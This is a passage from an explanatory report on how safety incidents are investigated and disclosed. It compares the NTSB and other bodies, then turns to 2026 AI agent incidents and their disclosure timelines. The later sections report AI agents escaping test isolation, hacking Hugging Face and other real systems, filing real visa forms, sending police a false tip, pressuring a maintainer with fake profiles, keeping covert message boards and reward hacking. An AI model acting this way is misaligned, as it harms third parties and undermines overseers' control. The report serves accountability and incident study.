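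Unlike competitors and litigants, investors are often entitled to hear a listed company's bad news. Since December 2023 the SEC has required most listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The company may leave out technical details that would hamper its response. The attorney general can authorise a delay for national security or public safety, but not to prevent a fall in the share price. Boeing's settlement with the SEC shows that a company can also face regulatory action for reassuring investors while withholding details.

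### Four questions about a secrecy claim

A company that asks for secrecy will usually describe the whole report as sensitive. The request is easier to judge once it is clear exactly what the company wants to withhold, from whom and for how long, and who decides.

| | What is withheld | From whom | For how long | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO's evaluations | Ratings and findings; licensees must still report significant safety problems to the NRC | The public | No end date | INPO |
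| Tesla's robotaxi narratives | The whole description of each crash | The public and competitors, but not NHTSA | Most of a year | Tesla, subject to review by NHTSA |
| Device malfunction summaries | Individual malfunctions | Doctors and patients, but not the FDA | Up to two decades | The FDA |
| Capital One's forensic report | The full analysis | The customers suing the bank, but not its regulators | Until the court's order | A judge |

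The first question separates facts from opinions and designs. INPO's claim to secrecy is fairly strong because it covers the judgement of peers, while the NRC publishes the licensees' event reports. Tesla's claim was weaker because the company withheld where the car was, what it hit and who was driving, most of which a bystander could have seen.

A company can keep safety information from competitors and still share it with people who could prevent harm. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues note in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025) that the chief executive of Anthropic warned publicly about AI and biological weapons while the company's supporting studies stayed private. Publishing such studies might help someone build a weapon, but that is no reason to withhold them from a government laboratory with the right security clearance. If the company's real concern is competitors, it can give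 the regulator everything and publish a version without the technical details.

Most commercial secrets lose value with time. A company may need a few weeks to repair a fault before describing it, and it may need to wait perhaps a year until a software version is too old to interest a competitor. It should therefore be able to name a date or an event after which it will publish. This reasoning doesn't apply to INPO's argument about candour, because staff who expect publication in 10 years may still hold back today.

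The company knows best what would help a competitor, so it should be the first to propose what to withhold. It should not make the final decision, because it benefits from secrecy while much of the harm falls on other people. NHTSA's order allows the agency to review what companies mark as confidential, but the agency expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year. Most confidentiality claims will therefore probably stand unless outsiders object, and they have to do so without having read what the company removed.

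## Who investigates an accident, and with what powers

If a company leaves something out of its account of an accident, outsiders can discover it only by getting access to the evidence. Some investigators can get that access more easily than others. The table lists five common forms of investigation, starting with the one the company controls most.

| Form | Who sets the scope | How investigators get evidence | Who edits the text | Who follows up |
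|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Managers | Managers give them access | Managers | The company |
| Law firm hired by the company | The company, in its instructions to the firm | The company tells staff to cooperate | The firm, but the company decides what to publish | Usually nobody |
| Outsiders invited on agreed terms | Both sides, in the agreement | The agreement says what they may see | The outsiders, often after the company has checked for secrets | The outsiders, if the company asks them back |
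| Regulator | The regulator | Legal powers to inspect and demand records | The regulator | The regulator, with orders and fines |
| Statutory body separate from the regulator | The body itself | Legal powers, often including custody of the evidence | The body itself | The body, which can publicise inaction but not punish it |

An internal review is quick, as Boeing's was after the Lion Air crash, and the reviewers know the product. But if they trace an accident to management, they have to tell those managers, who then decide what to tell anyone else. A law firm can criticise the managers more freely, as Quinn Emanuel did at Cruise, though its client still chooses which questions it investigates.

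When a company invites outside experts to investigate, as OpenAI did in 2026, their independence depends on their agreement with the company. They are much more independent if it allows them to choose which staff to interview and to publish without the company's consent than if it allows neither.

A regulator can investigate without the company's consent. However, witnesses may be as wary of the regulator as pilots were of the FAA, and the regulator may itself have contributed to the accident. The FAA certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control, so an inquiry into a mid-air collision may have to examine the FAA's own actions. Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) from the Department of Transportation in 1974 for this reason, according to Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work*.

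The most independent investigations are usually slow, but a company with a dangerous fault has to act within days. A serious accident therefore often needs several kinds of investigation at once.

### An NTSB investigation, step by step

Proposals for investigating other technologies often use the NTSB as a model. In a paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Dixon and Frase recommend an independent board to find the root causes of significant AI incidents.

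An NTSB investigation starts when somebody notifies the agency. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* requires an aircraft's operator to do this immediately after an accident, which means an event that kills or seriously hurts somebody or substantially damages the aircraft. The operator must also immediately report certain serious incidents, including a fire in flight, a flight control failure and an airliner landing on a taxiway. Some of these are near misses. The list of these incidents leaves much less to interpretation than the hospitals' definitions of harm.

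Until the NTSB takes custody, nobody may move the wreckage except to free people, protect it from further damage or protect the public. The operator must keep the flight and voice recorders, the maintenance records and every internal memo about the accident. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who knowingly conceals part of an aircraft after an accident can go to prison for up to 10 years. The civil penalties for breaking some of the other rules are trivial for an airline, at most $1,850 per violation in 2022.

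The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) lets National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigators enter the accident site, take away wreckage, copy records of any date and question anyone with relevant knowledge. They can also issue subpoenas (legal orders to testify or produce evidence), which a federal court can enforce. The NTSB alone decides when and how to test the evidence, so a manufacturer can't take a suspect part back to its own laboratory first. The NTSB's investigation has priority over those of other federal agencies unless somebody may have committed a crime.

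A witness may bring one representative, who can be a lawyer, to an interview. The representative may not add to the testimony or argue for the witness's employer, and the investigator can remove one who does. These limits matter when the employer is paying for the lawyer.

The NTSB has only about 400 employees. NTSB's *The Investigative Process* puts its workload at about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year, while NTSB's *The Party System* puts it at about 2,000. With either workload, a staff that small can't include an expert on every engine and valve, so the NTSB borrows experts from the companies involved. A company that lends experts becomes a party to the investigation.

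Only the FAA has a right to be a party to an NTSB accident investigation. The NTSB chooses the others from organisations whose staff, products or activities were involved and that can supply technical help. Neither lawyers nor anyone representing insurers or people claiming damages may represent a party. Parties must promptly give the NTSB what they learn. If a party reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must give the NTSB the findings, even those it considers legally privileged.

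This arrangement has an obvious conflict of interest, because Boeing's engineers help examine Boeing's aircraft. RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, a study now more than 20 years old, judged that the party system worked well in most circumstances despite such conflicts. The main safeguard is that the parties help establish the facts but take no part in the analysis.

Groups of specialists gather the facts, and the head of each group writes a factual report. The parties check the reports for accuracy before the NTSB puts them in a public file called the docket. The NTSB's staff then work out the cause without the parties, who can contribute only by submitting proposed causes and recommendations in writing. Those submissions also go into the docket, so if a manufacturer blames the pilots, the pilots' union can read the argument and answer it.

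The NTSB can publish a company's commercially sensitive information if necessary to support a key finding, a recommendation or its conclusion about the cause. It must give the company at least 10 days' notice and a chance to comment, but the NTSB makes the final decision. Marking facts confidential, as Tesla did with its robotaxi crashes, is therefore not enough to keep them from the public in an NTSB investigation.

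In major cases the NTSB's five Board members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on the probable cause. They can also change the staff's draft report and its recommendations (NTSB 2024). In other cases the head of the relevant office can approve the report. The NTSB tries to finish within 12 to 24 months.

The NTSB cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations, but the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply to each one within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none. The department must give a timetable for anything it accepts and reasons for anything it refuses, and the NTSB publishes the replies. The department's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations. These deadlines don't apply to airlines and manufacturers.

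### The sanction on Boeing

On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight near Portland, Oregon. Boeing became a party to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation and two days later signed the usual agreement, which forbids parties from releasing information from the investigation or discussing the cause in public. The NTSB reminded Boeing of these restrictions in March.

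On 25 June a senior vice-president of Boeing gave journalists unpublished information about the investigation and speculated about possible causes. Two days later, the NTSB complained in a letter to Boeing's chief executive that some of what she said was either inaccurate or unknown to the NTSB (NTSB, 2024). Information unknown to the NTSB would be the more serious problem, because a party to an investigation may not withhold evidence from investigators.

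The NTSB considered removing Boeing from the investigation but let it remain a party, without access to the information investigators were producing or the right to question other participants at a hearing in August. The NTSB also planned to subpoena Boeing's witnesses. It objected to Boeing's description of the investigation as a search for the individual responsible for the door plug work, because the purpose was to find the probable cause. The NTSB said it would give details of Boeing's disclosures to the Justice Department's fraud prosecutors, who were already investigating the company in connection with the settlement over the earlier MAX crashes (NTSB, *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media*, 2024).

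ABC News' *US sanctions Boeing for sharing information about 737 Max 9 investigation* pointed out that the NTSB could not fine Boeing. The agency may have kept Boeing as a party because it needed the company's expertise. The main weakness of the party system is that its strongest penalty, expulsion, can also damage the investigation. Cutting off Boeing's access to investigative information avoided most of that damage, since Boeing still had to provide evidence. But parties normally use what they learn to start fixing faults before the final report, so the restriction may have reduced safety somewhat. The referral to prosecutors was a threat mainly because Boeing was already in trouble with them.

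### Prevention instead of blame

The NTSB's procedure reflects an international rule. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation. The *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015), published by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, adds that any proceedings to apportion blame or liability must be separate from the investigation. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation, and countries such as the one where the aircraft was made can take part. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* notes that a country with many citizens among the victims may also send an expert.

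The rule encourages witnesses to be candid, much as sending pilots' reports to NASA does. The U.S. Code extends this protection to lawsuits by barring the use of any part of a Board report as evidence in a suit for damages arising from the accident. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which a judge excluded the NTSB's report and the parts of an expert's statement that depended on it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 835.2 Definitions* limits the ban to the report containing the Board's determinations, such as the probable cause, so lawyers can still use the investigators' factual reports. A victim's family can therefore show a jury the results of a test on a failed part, but has to hire its own expert to explain why the failure caused the crash.

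Annex 13 works only if governments follow it. CAPA's *ICAO updates accident investigation framework to address conflicts of interest* cites a figure from the airlines' trade association that only 48% of accidents since 2018 had a published final report. That figure exaggerates the problem, because some investigations will still have been under way. The law firm DAC Beachcroft considers parallel criminal or judicial proceedings the most common cause of delay. Some countries suspend the safety investigation or restrict investigators' access to evidence until the criminal case is over.

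A government may also have its own reasons to stop an investigation, particularly if somebody may have brought the aircraft down deliberately. ICAO (2026) announced new standards in March 2026 to prevent conflicts of interest from halting or compromising investigations. They apply from November 2028. According to a presentation by Thormodsson, they allow a country to hand the investigation to another country or a regional body, or to invite outside observers. These steps are optional, so a government that wants to hide something could presumably decline to take them.

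### Chemical plants, hospitals and computer networks

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) resembles the NTSB in most respects. It is separate from the regulators, it can issue subpoenas, and Congress has barred the use of its conclusions in damages suits. But for two decades companies had no duty to notify it of accidents. Congress told the CSB in 1990 to require these reports, but the CSB did so only in 2020, after losing a court case. Companies now have eight hours to report a chemical release that kills or seriously injures someone or causes substantial property damage.

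The CSB also lacks the NTSB's priority over other agencies. After an explosion at a fertiliser business in West, Texas, killed 15 people in 2013, federal explosives agents controlled the site for weeks, and the CSB complained that it had lost evidence as a result.

In 2025 the White House proposed closing the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) by the end of September 2026. Congress funded it for that fiscal year anyway. Although the CSB is legally independent, it could still lose its funding because Congress must approve its budget each year.

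England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which began work in October 2023, protects witnesses much more than the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does. The NTSB may put interview transcripts in its public docket, although witnesses can object. The Health and Care Act 2022 makes it an offence to disclose most of what HSSIB collects in an investigation. Someone who wants that material for a court case generally has to persuade the High Court that the interests of justice outweigh the harm to future investigations. A nurse can therefore explain a drug error candidly, but the patient's family may never read her explanation. The police or a coroner can still question her.

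HSSIB may soon become part of the regulator. In July 2025 Penny Dash's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* recommended moving it into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. The government accepted the recommendation, though the move requires legislation. HSSIB would become a distinct branch of the commission, and the law could still keep what staff tell its investigators secret. But staff would have to trust that none of it reached the commission's inspectors.

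The Cyber Safety Review Board had no power to compel evidence and relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022 under an executive order, with members from government and industry. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) still concluded that avoidable failures at Microsoft had let hackers read American officials' email. Microsoft had published a probable explanation in September 2023 and told the board in November that it was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

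Persistent outsiders can thus achieve something without subpoenas. But Microsoft had a strong reason to cooperate, because the government is a major customer, and another company might have refused. The board also had no statute of its own, so the department could easily get rid of it without asking Congress. In January 2025 the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, which was then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies and never finished that review.

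### How many recommendations lead to action

Estimates of the NTSB's success vary widely because people count different things. An old AVweb article, *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*, gives the NTSB's own figure of almost 82% for about the first 12,100 recommendations. The total now exceeds 15,800. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* reports that in 2025 the agency closed 67 recommendations because it found the response acceptable and nine because it did not, which would make that year's success rate 88%.

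The 88% figure excludes recommendations that are still open. The NTSB issued 131 new ones in 2025, so the backlog grew unless the agency closed many others for different reasons. If a regulator puts off a decision for 10 years, that does not count as a refusal, even though passengers are no safer in the meantime.

Counts by journalists are less favourable. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* examined recommendations made since 2000, including 1,396 to the FAA. The NTSB had closed nearly a quarter of those 1,396 as unacceptable or replaced them after a later crash. A replacement may be an improvement, but the later crash suggests that the original recommendation had not solved the problem. The rail regulator had acted on only five of 81 recommendations, according to *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026), an article on the railway news site Trains.com.

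Even a disaster that gets national attention may not lead to quick safety changes. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB finished its investigation in a year and made 50 recommendations. Six months later its chair criticised the lack of progress (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). The FAA, which had received nearly three dozen of the recommendations, told The Air Current, an aviation news service, that it had fully addressed seven and planned to fully address more than half by the end of 2027. The NTSB had published the FAA's official replies, so outsiders could see that they were vague about some of the others.

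The NTSB does not have to pay for what it recommends, and some of its recommendations may cost more than they are worth, so adopting all of them is not necessarily the goal. These figures do not measure how many accidents the recommendations prevented.

### What victims lose

Families of people killed in an accident have good reason to resent a system like the NTSB's. The manufacturer's engineers help with the investigation, but the families' lawyers can't take part. The official explanation of how their relatives died can't be used in their lawsuit. Investigators who refuse to blame anyone may also seem to be protecting whoever was responsible.

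The usual reply is that others can investigate blame at the same time. The NTSB's rules let other federal agencies run their own inquiries, and if the event proves to be a crime, the police or the FBI take the lead. After a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, the Dutch Safety Board published its findings on the cause in 2015, while prosecutors built a separate case, and a Dutch court convicted three men in 2022. Wei and Heim similarly suggest that a government that wants reporting to support both learning and accountability may need a separate system for each.

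This reply is convincing when safety investigators publish the facts, as the NTSB does, because families then have evidence that would have been slow and expensive for them to collect. It is weaker in English hospitals, where most of the testimony stays secret and a family may be unable to afford its own inquiry. It also depends on somebody pursuing the question of blame to the end. In November 2025 a federal judge dismissed the criminal charge against Boeing over the 737 MAX at the prosecutors' request, despite objections from relatives of people killed in the crashes.

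Combining the safety investigation with the criminal one would probably not have helped the crash victims' relatives. Prosecutors could still have dropped the charge against Boeing, and its engineers would have had more reason to keep quiet about MCAS.

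## How the AI incidents of 2026 came to light

A company may not find out for months that its AI model has broken into someone else's computer system, because a break-in doesn't necessarily stop anything from working. By contrast, an airline usually knows within hours that one of its aircraft has crashed. Most of the incidents that AI developers disclosed in 2026 happened while someone was testing or training AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task without a person directing each step. The developers often had a record of what the agent had done, but nobody had read it.

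### What happened and when

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from the environment that was supposed to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the intrusion on 26 August.

In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to data from Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and to three other systems. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing The Guardian. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the consequences for privacy minor and said the agent did not appear to have obtained citizens' personal data.

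On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious of the three, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

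The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another case on 4 August. It had deliberately given Anthropic's Mythos 5 model internet access for a test, and agents running on the model targeted real people and organisations. A letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, describes the worst incident, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake profiles to pressure the person in charge of it.

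Other developers had similar incidents. Meta said in August that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. In September, after a press report, Google confirmed an incident during a May test of its Gemini model. WIRED also mentions a similar incident at Moonshot, a Chinese developer.

Anthropic disclosed further incidents on 9 October. A Claude model could not open a practice version of a government form, so it found the real one and submitted that. The State Department counted 20 visa applications submitted this way and processed none of them. Another model, which was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved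 homicide*, reports that the police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

All dates in the table are in 2026 unless it gives another year.

| Incident | Event | Developer detected it | Those affected were told | Public disclosure | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | The victim |
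| OpenAI and Services Australia | June | August | Mid-September | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | The developer |
| Anthropic, fourth organisation | January | August | Unknown | September | The developer |
| Mythos 5 in the UK institute's test | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 4 August | The tester |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August | The developer |
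| Google's Gemini | May | Unknown | Unknown | September | The press |
| Anthropic, visa forms | August 2025 (19 forms), May (one form) | Unknown | 8 October | 9 October | The developer |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | The developer and the police, on the same day |

The 2025 date for most of the visa forms comes from a State Department official's account in *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), an article on the opinion site PJ Media. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, gives the months as May and August but no year. If that August was in 2026, Anthropic told the department about those forms after five to ten weeks rather than more than a year.

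### Where the time went

Hoefer points out that an incident like the Philadelphia tip has separate dates for the event, its detection and the notice to those affected. The next table shows the delays between these dates in days. Where only the month is known, it gives the shortest and longest possible delay, and it counts mid-September as the 15th.

| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Event to notice |
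|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 9 | Same day | 9 |
| OpenAI and Services Australia | 32–91 | 15–45 | 77–106 |
| Anthropic, earliest of the three organisations | 85–114 | 3 | 88–117 |
| Anthropic, fourth organisation | 182–242 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic, visa forms of August 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | 403–433 |
| Anthropic, visa form of May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | 130–160 |
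| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | 72 | 9 | 81 |

Most of the delay usually came before the developer knew about the incident. Anthropic took 81 days to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip, and it had not noticed the tip for the first 72. A deadline that starts when the company detects an incident could have shortened the delay by at most nine days. Anthropic could have shortened it further only by reading its agents' records sooner.

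Services Australia is the exception, because OpenAI knew about the intrusion for two to six weeks before it told the government. It had told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection. OpenAI may have spent part of the delay establishing what the agent had reached. But a first warning need not contain a complete explanation, and a government can hardly protect its systems from an intrusion it does not know about.

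### The victim noticed first

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without help from OpenAI. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack over a weekend, but that nobody yet knew which model was behind it. The company had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

Its staff had used AI to pick out the attack from everyday security alerts and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial models for the analysis, but the providers' safety filters, which are meant to stop attackers, blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. They then switched to a model they could run on their own machines.

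On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asked the company whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its internal systems, which at first seemed unrelated. OpenAI staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials and had also found an OpenAI address in its own investigation.

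OpenAI would probably have warned Hugging Face about the credentials anyway. But the two companies could establish the connection in a day only because Hugging Face had already done its share of the investigation.

Few victims are as well equipped to notice an incident as an AI company with its own security team. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations that its models had broken into, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for almost three months but looked for it only after Anthropic called. Their spam filter had caught it, so nobody had reason to look sooner.

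### Warning signs inside OpenAI

OpenAI had evidence of the problem about six and a half weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in internal software meant for something else, and the notes grew into an improvised message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw agents accessing the internet without permission.

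| Date | What OpenAI staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Use of the message board and forbidden internet access | Not stated in OpenAI's report |
| 27 June | An alert about suspicious network activity, which responders traced to a test whose agents were using the board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Evidence that agents had taken control of the internal software | They shut the software down, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had found |
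| 7 July | | They resumed cybersecurity tests |

On 8 July agents got onto the internet again and started a new message board. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the first board or understand what it meant. Their repairs addressed the immediate damage, which is the fourth of Westrum's six responses to a warning. Someone who knew about the notes might have asked why the agents were cooperating and whether they would try again.

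WIRED asked why staff who knew about the board had not told the security chief, Dane Stuckey. A spokesperson repeated the report's admission that some early signals could, with hindsight, have triggered an earlier response. Stuckey had written that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". His statement is consistent with the report but does not explain why he had not been told. Responders had connected suspicious activity with the board nine days before 6 July, so the information had reached the people who handle incidents but not their leaders.

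Forbidden internet access was an unambiguous warning sign. OpenAI had deliberately turned off other safeguards to measure what its models could do, so isolation from the internet was the main protection outsiders had left. The other signs look clearer in hindsight than they were, because OpenAI's report lists the alerts that turned out to matter and leaves out the harmless ones that staff presumably dealt with in the same weeks.

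WIRED also asks why no alert came until 5 July when the internal software had failed on 4 July. This criticism is weaker, since OpenAI says the failure happened late on 4 July and the gap may have been only a few hours.

OpenAI now plans for automated monitors to alert staff to severe incidents within 30 minutes, and for work to pause if nobody responds in time. This would help with incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where agents were active for days before anyone at OpenAI made the connection. It would have helped less in June, when staff received the alert and decided to carry on. For cases like that, staff need a rule about which events require them to stop a test and whom they must tell.

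### One disclosure leads to another search

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion. It found signs of trouble on the first day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified all three incidents. Its records of the earliest dated from April.

Of the 141,006 test runs searched, six had led to unauthorised access. Nobody could read that many transcripts in a day, so Anthropic used AI agents to search them. Anthropic later explained that the search had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Its staff found them in August while collecting material for an outside review of the incidents by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The missed transcripts contained the fourth incident.

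Anthropic then widened the search to tests in which it had deliberately given models internet access, and to less serious behaviour. It found the false murder tip on 28 September. The model had sent the tip on 18 July, five days before the first search began, but Anthropic had focused that search on cybersecurity tests.

In its July account, Anthropic contrasted its "proactive review" with OpenAI's experience. The word "proactive" is only partly fair. Nobody outside had complained to Anthropic, and it could have kept quiet about intrusions that the victims it reached had not noticed. But Anthropic said in the same account that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review. It also said in its comparison that the affected organisations had not detected the activity, although it was still trying to reach one of them.

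Anthropic said that neither it nor Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, knew about the misconfiguration until the review. In a follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress asked whether anyone at either company had noticed anomalous activity, such as unexpected network traffic, before 23 July. They said Anthropic had left this question unanswered. They also asked who, if anyone, was responsible for checking the network logs. These questions matter because staff at OpenAI had seen the traffic in its own incident long before its leaders understood the problem.

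### Questions from outside

Google confirmed its incident only after a press report. When a journalist publishes first, the public cannot tell whether the company would have disclosed the incident otherwise.

Outsiders also pressed OpenAI for more information after it had accepted responsibility. Fortune (2026) reported that on 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident because the company was still investigating. The next day OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. Four days later Hugging Face, the victim, published a 23-page account, while OpenAI added a seven-point update to its original post, according to Fortune. By then Hugging Face had told the public more than OpenAI had, even though the agents had started out in OpenAI's systems.

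In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the incident, and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena two days before the technical report came out. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, says the letter called for more details, while WIRED describes it as a request to preserve evidence. OpenAI had already promised in July to publish, so neither the letter nor the subpoena could have prompted that promise. They may have affected how much detail the report included, but the dates alone can't establish that.

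Government agencies sometimes added facts that the developer had left out. Anthropic's October account did not name the agency that had received the real form. The State Department identified itself as that agency and gave the number of applications, so readers learned that the form was a visa application and that there were 20 of them.

### First accounts and later ones

First accounts are often wrong, and both companies labelled theirs provisional. The comparison below covers the main points that later information changed.

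| First account | What became known later |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 21 July: its security team discovered the activity "internally" | The alert came three days after Hugging Face had told the public, and staff had seen related behaviour in May and June |
| OpenAI, 21 July: the tests ran in "a highly isolated environment" | Agents in the same research environment had reached the internet without permission by 26 May |
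| OpenAI, 21 July: one of the models was a "pre-release" model | On 28 July OpenAI called it a research prototype that it had never meant to release |
| Anthropic, 30 July: three incidents | A fourth incident, in transcripts that the first search had missed |
| Anthropic, 30 July: closer to an operational failure than a failure of model alignment | Anthropic's later assessment expressed most concern about reckless behaviour by Mythos 5 |

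OpenAI (2026) truthfully wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and the next paragraph credited Hugging Face with stopping the intrusion. But a reader could easily conclude that the two companies had found the activity at about the same time, because the post omitted the dates that would have shown otherwise. Its headline also described the companies as "partnering" to address the incident. The dates appeared five weeks later in the much franker technical report.

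The technical report also revealed that in May, agents in a separate run had used other people's leaked credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no connection between the May incident and the July attack. The public learned of the May incident three months after it happened, as a by-product of an investigation into something else.

Anthropic's count rose because it kept searching and published what it found, as it should with a provisional account. Its explanation is more open to dispute. In July it stressed that the models had reasonably believed they were in a simulation. That fits the model that stopped once it realised a target was real, but not Opus 4.7, which recognised that it had reached a real company and continued. Anthropic reported both facts and conceded that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were not ideal behaviour. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns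 Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the later assessment put more weight on that model's recklessness.

By October Anthropic was attributing most of the newly disclosed behaviour to what it calls persistence, in which a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction when it should stop. It said it was changing its training to make this less likely. The October cases were different events, so this does not contradict the July explanation, which was a faulty test environment. But a company's explanation affects whether it repairs the environment or changes the model, and blaming the environment is less embarrassing for a company that sells the model.

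The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting Claude's false homicide tip "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*. They put the delay at two months, though it was closer to three. Anthropic said that Claude seemed to have been producing example content and had not been trying to mislead anyone. That may well be right, but it doesn't address the police's complaint about the delay. Anthropic had ended the automated test that produced the tip and added a further check for future tests. These changes should prevent a repetition but would not by themselves make the next unexpected incident easier to notice.

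### Why nobody can count the incidents that remain hidden

The public learned of nearly all these events between 16 July and 9 October, although some were much older. The timing of the disclosures is weak evidence of when agents began to misbehave, because companies started looking in July. As with pilots' reports to NASA, the number of reports depends on how hard people look as well as on how many incidents occur.

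Even the companies that searched did not search everything. Anthropic's rate of one run in 23,500 applies only to the tests in its first search and the incidents that the search could recognise. It can't be applied to OpenAI or Google, whose models, tests and safeguards differ. The organisations also counted in different units. Anthropic treated four runs against the same organisation as one incident, the State Department counted every form, and OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September.

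Comparing two independent searches of the same records gives an estimate of how many incidents both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 10 incidents and another finds eight, with five on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's incidents, so she probably found about half of all incidents, which puts the total at about 16. Together they found 13, so about three are still missing. Anthropic's first search and the one that found the fourth incident covered different transcripts, so they can't be compared in this way. The method also underestimates the total if some incidents are hard for any reviewer to spot, as a form submitted to an ordinary website might be.

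A search cannot find an event that left no record, and outsiders do not know which records each company keeps. Victims' reports fill only some of the gaps, because many victims never notice what happened. If a developer has announced no incidents, it may have had none, may not have looked for any, or may have found one and kept quiet, and outsiders cannot tell which from its silence.

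## The investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Two reports on the Hugging Face intrusion came out on 26 August 2026, one by OpenAI and the other by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety. OpenAI had let the researchers into its offices to examine the records. OpenAI's report has 37 pages and theirs has 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outside inquiry is probably the closest the AI industry has come to an independent accident investigation, although OpenAI set or negotiated most of the conditions.

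The reports cover different ground, and neither explains why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue in June.

| Subject | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 20 April to late July | Almost entirely 7–13 July |
| How the agents reasoned and worked together | In outline | In detail, with counts and quotations |
| How training encouraged the behaviour | Covered | Out of scope |
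| The agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July | Covered | Out of scope |
| Whether safeguards would have worked | Covered, using OpenAI's own tests | Out of scope |
| Why staff did not stop the tests | Left to a separate internal review | Out of scope |

### OpenAI's investigation of itself

OpenAI could examine evidence that no outsider saw, including records of how it had trained the models. Its staff used automated monitors to search millions of past runs for behaviour like that in July. A companion post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), lists four patterns that contributed to the incident:

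- Agents looked for ways to earn a passing score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking.
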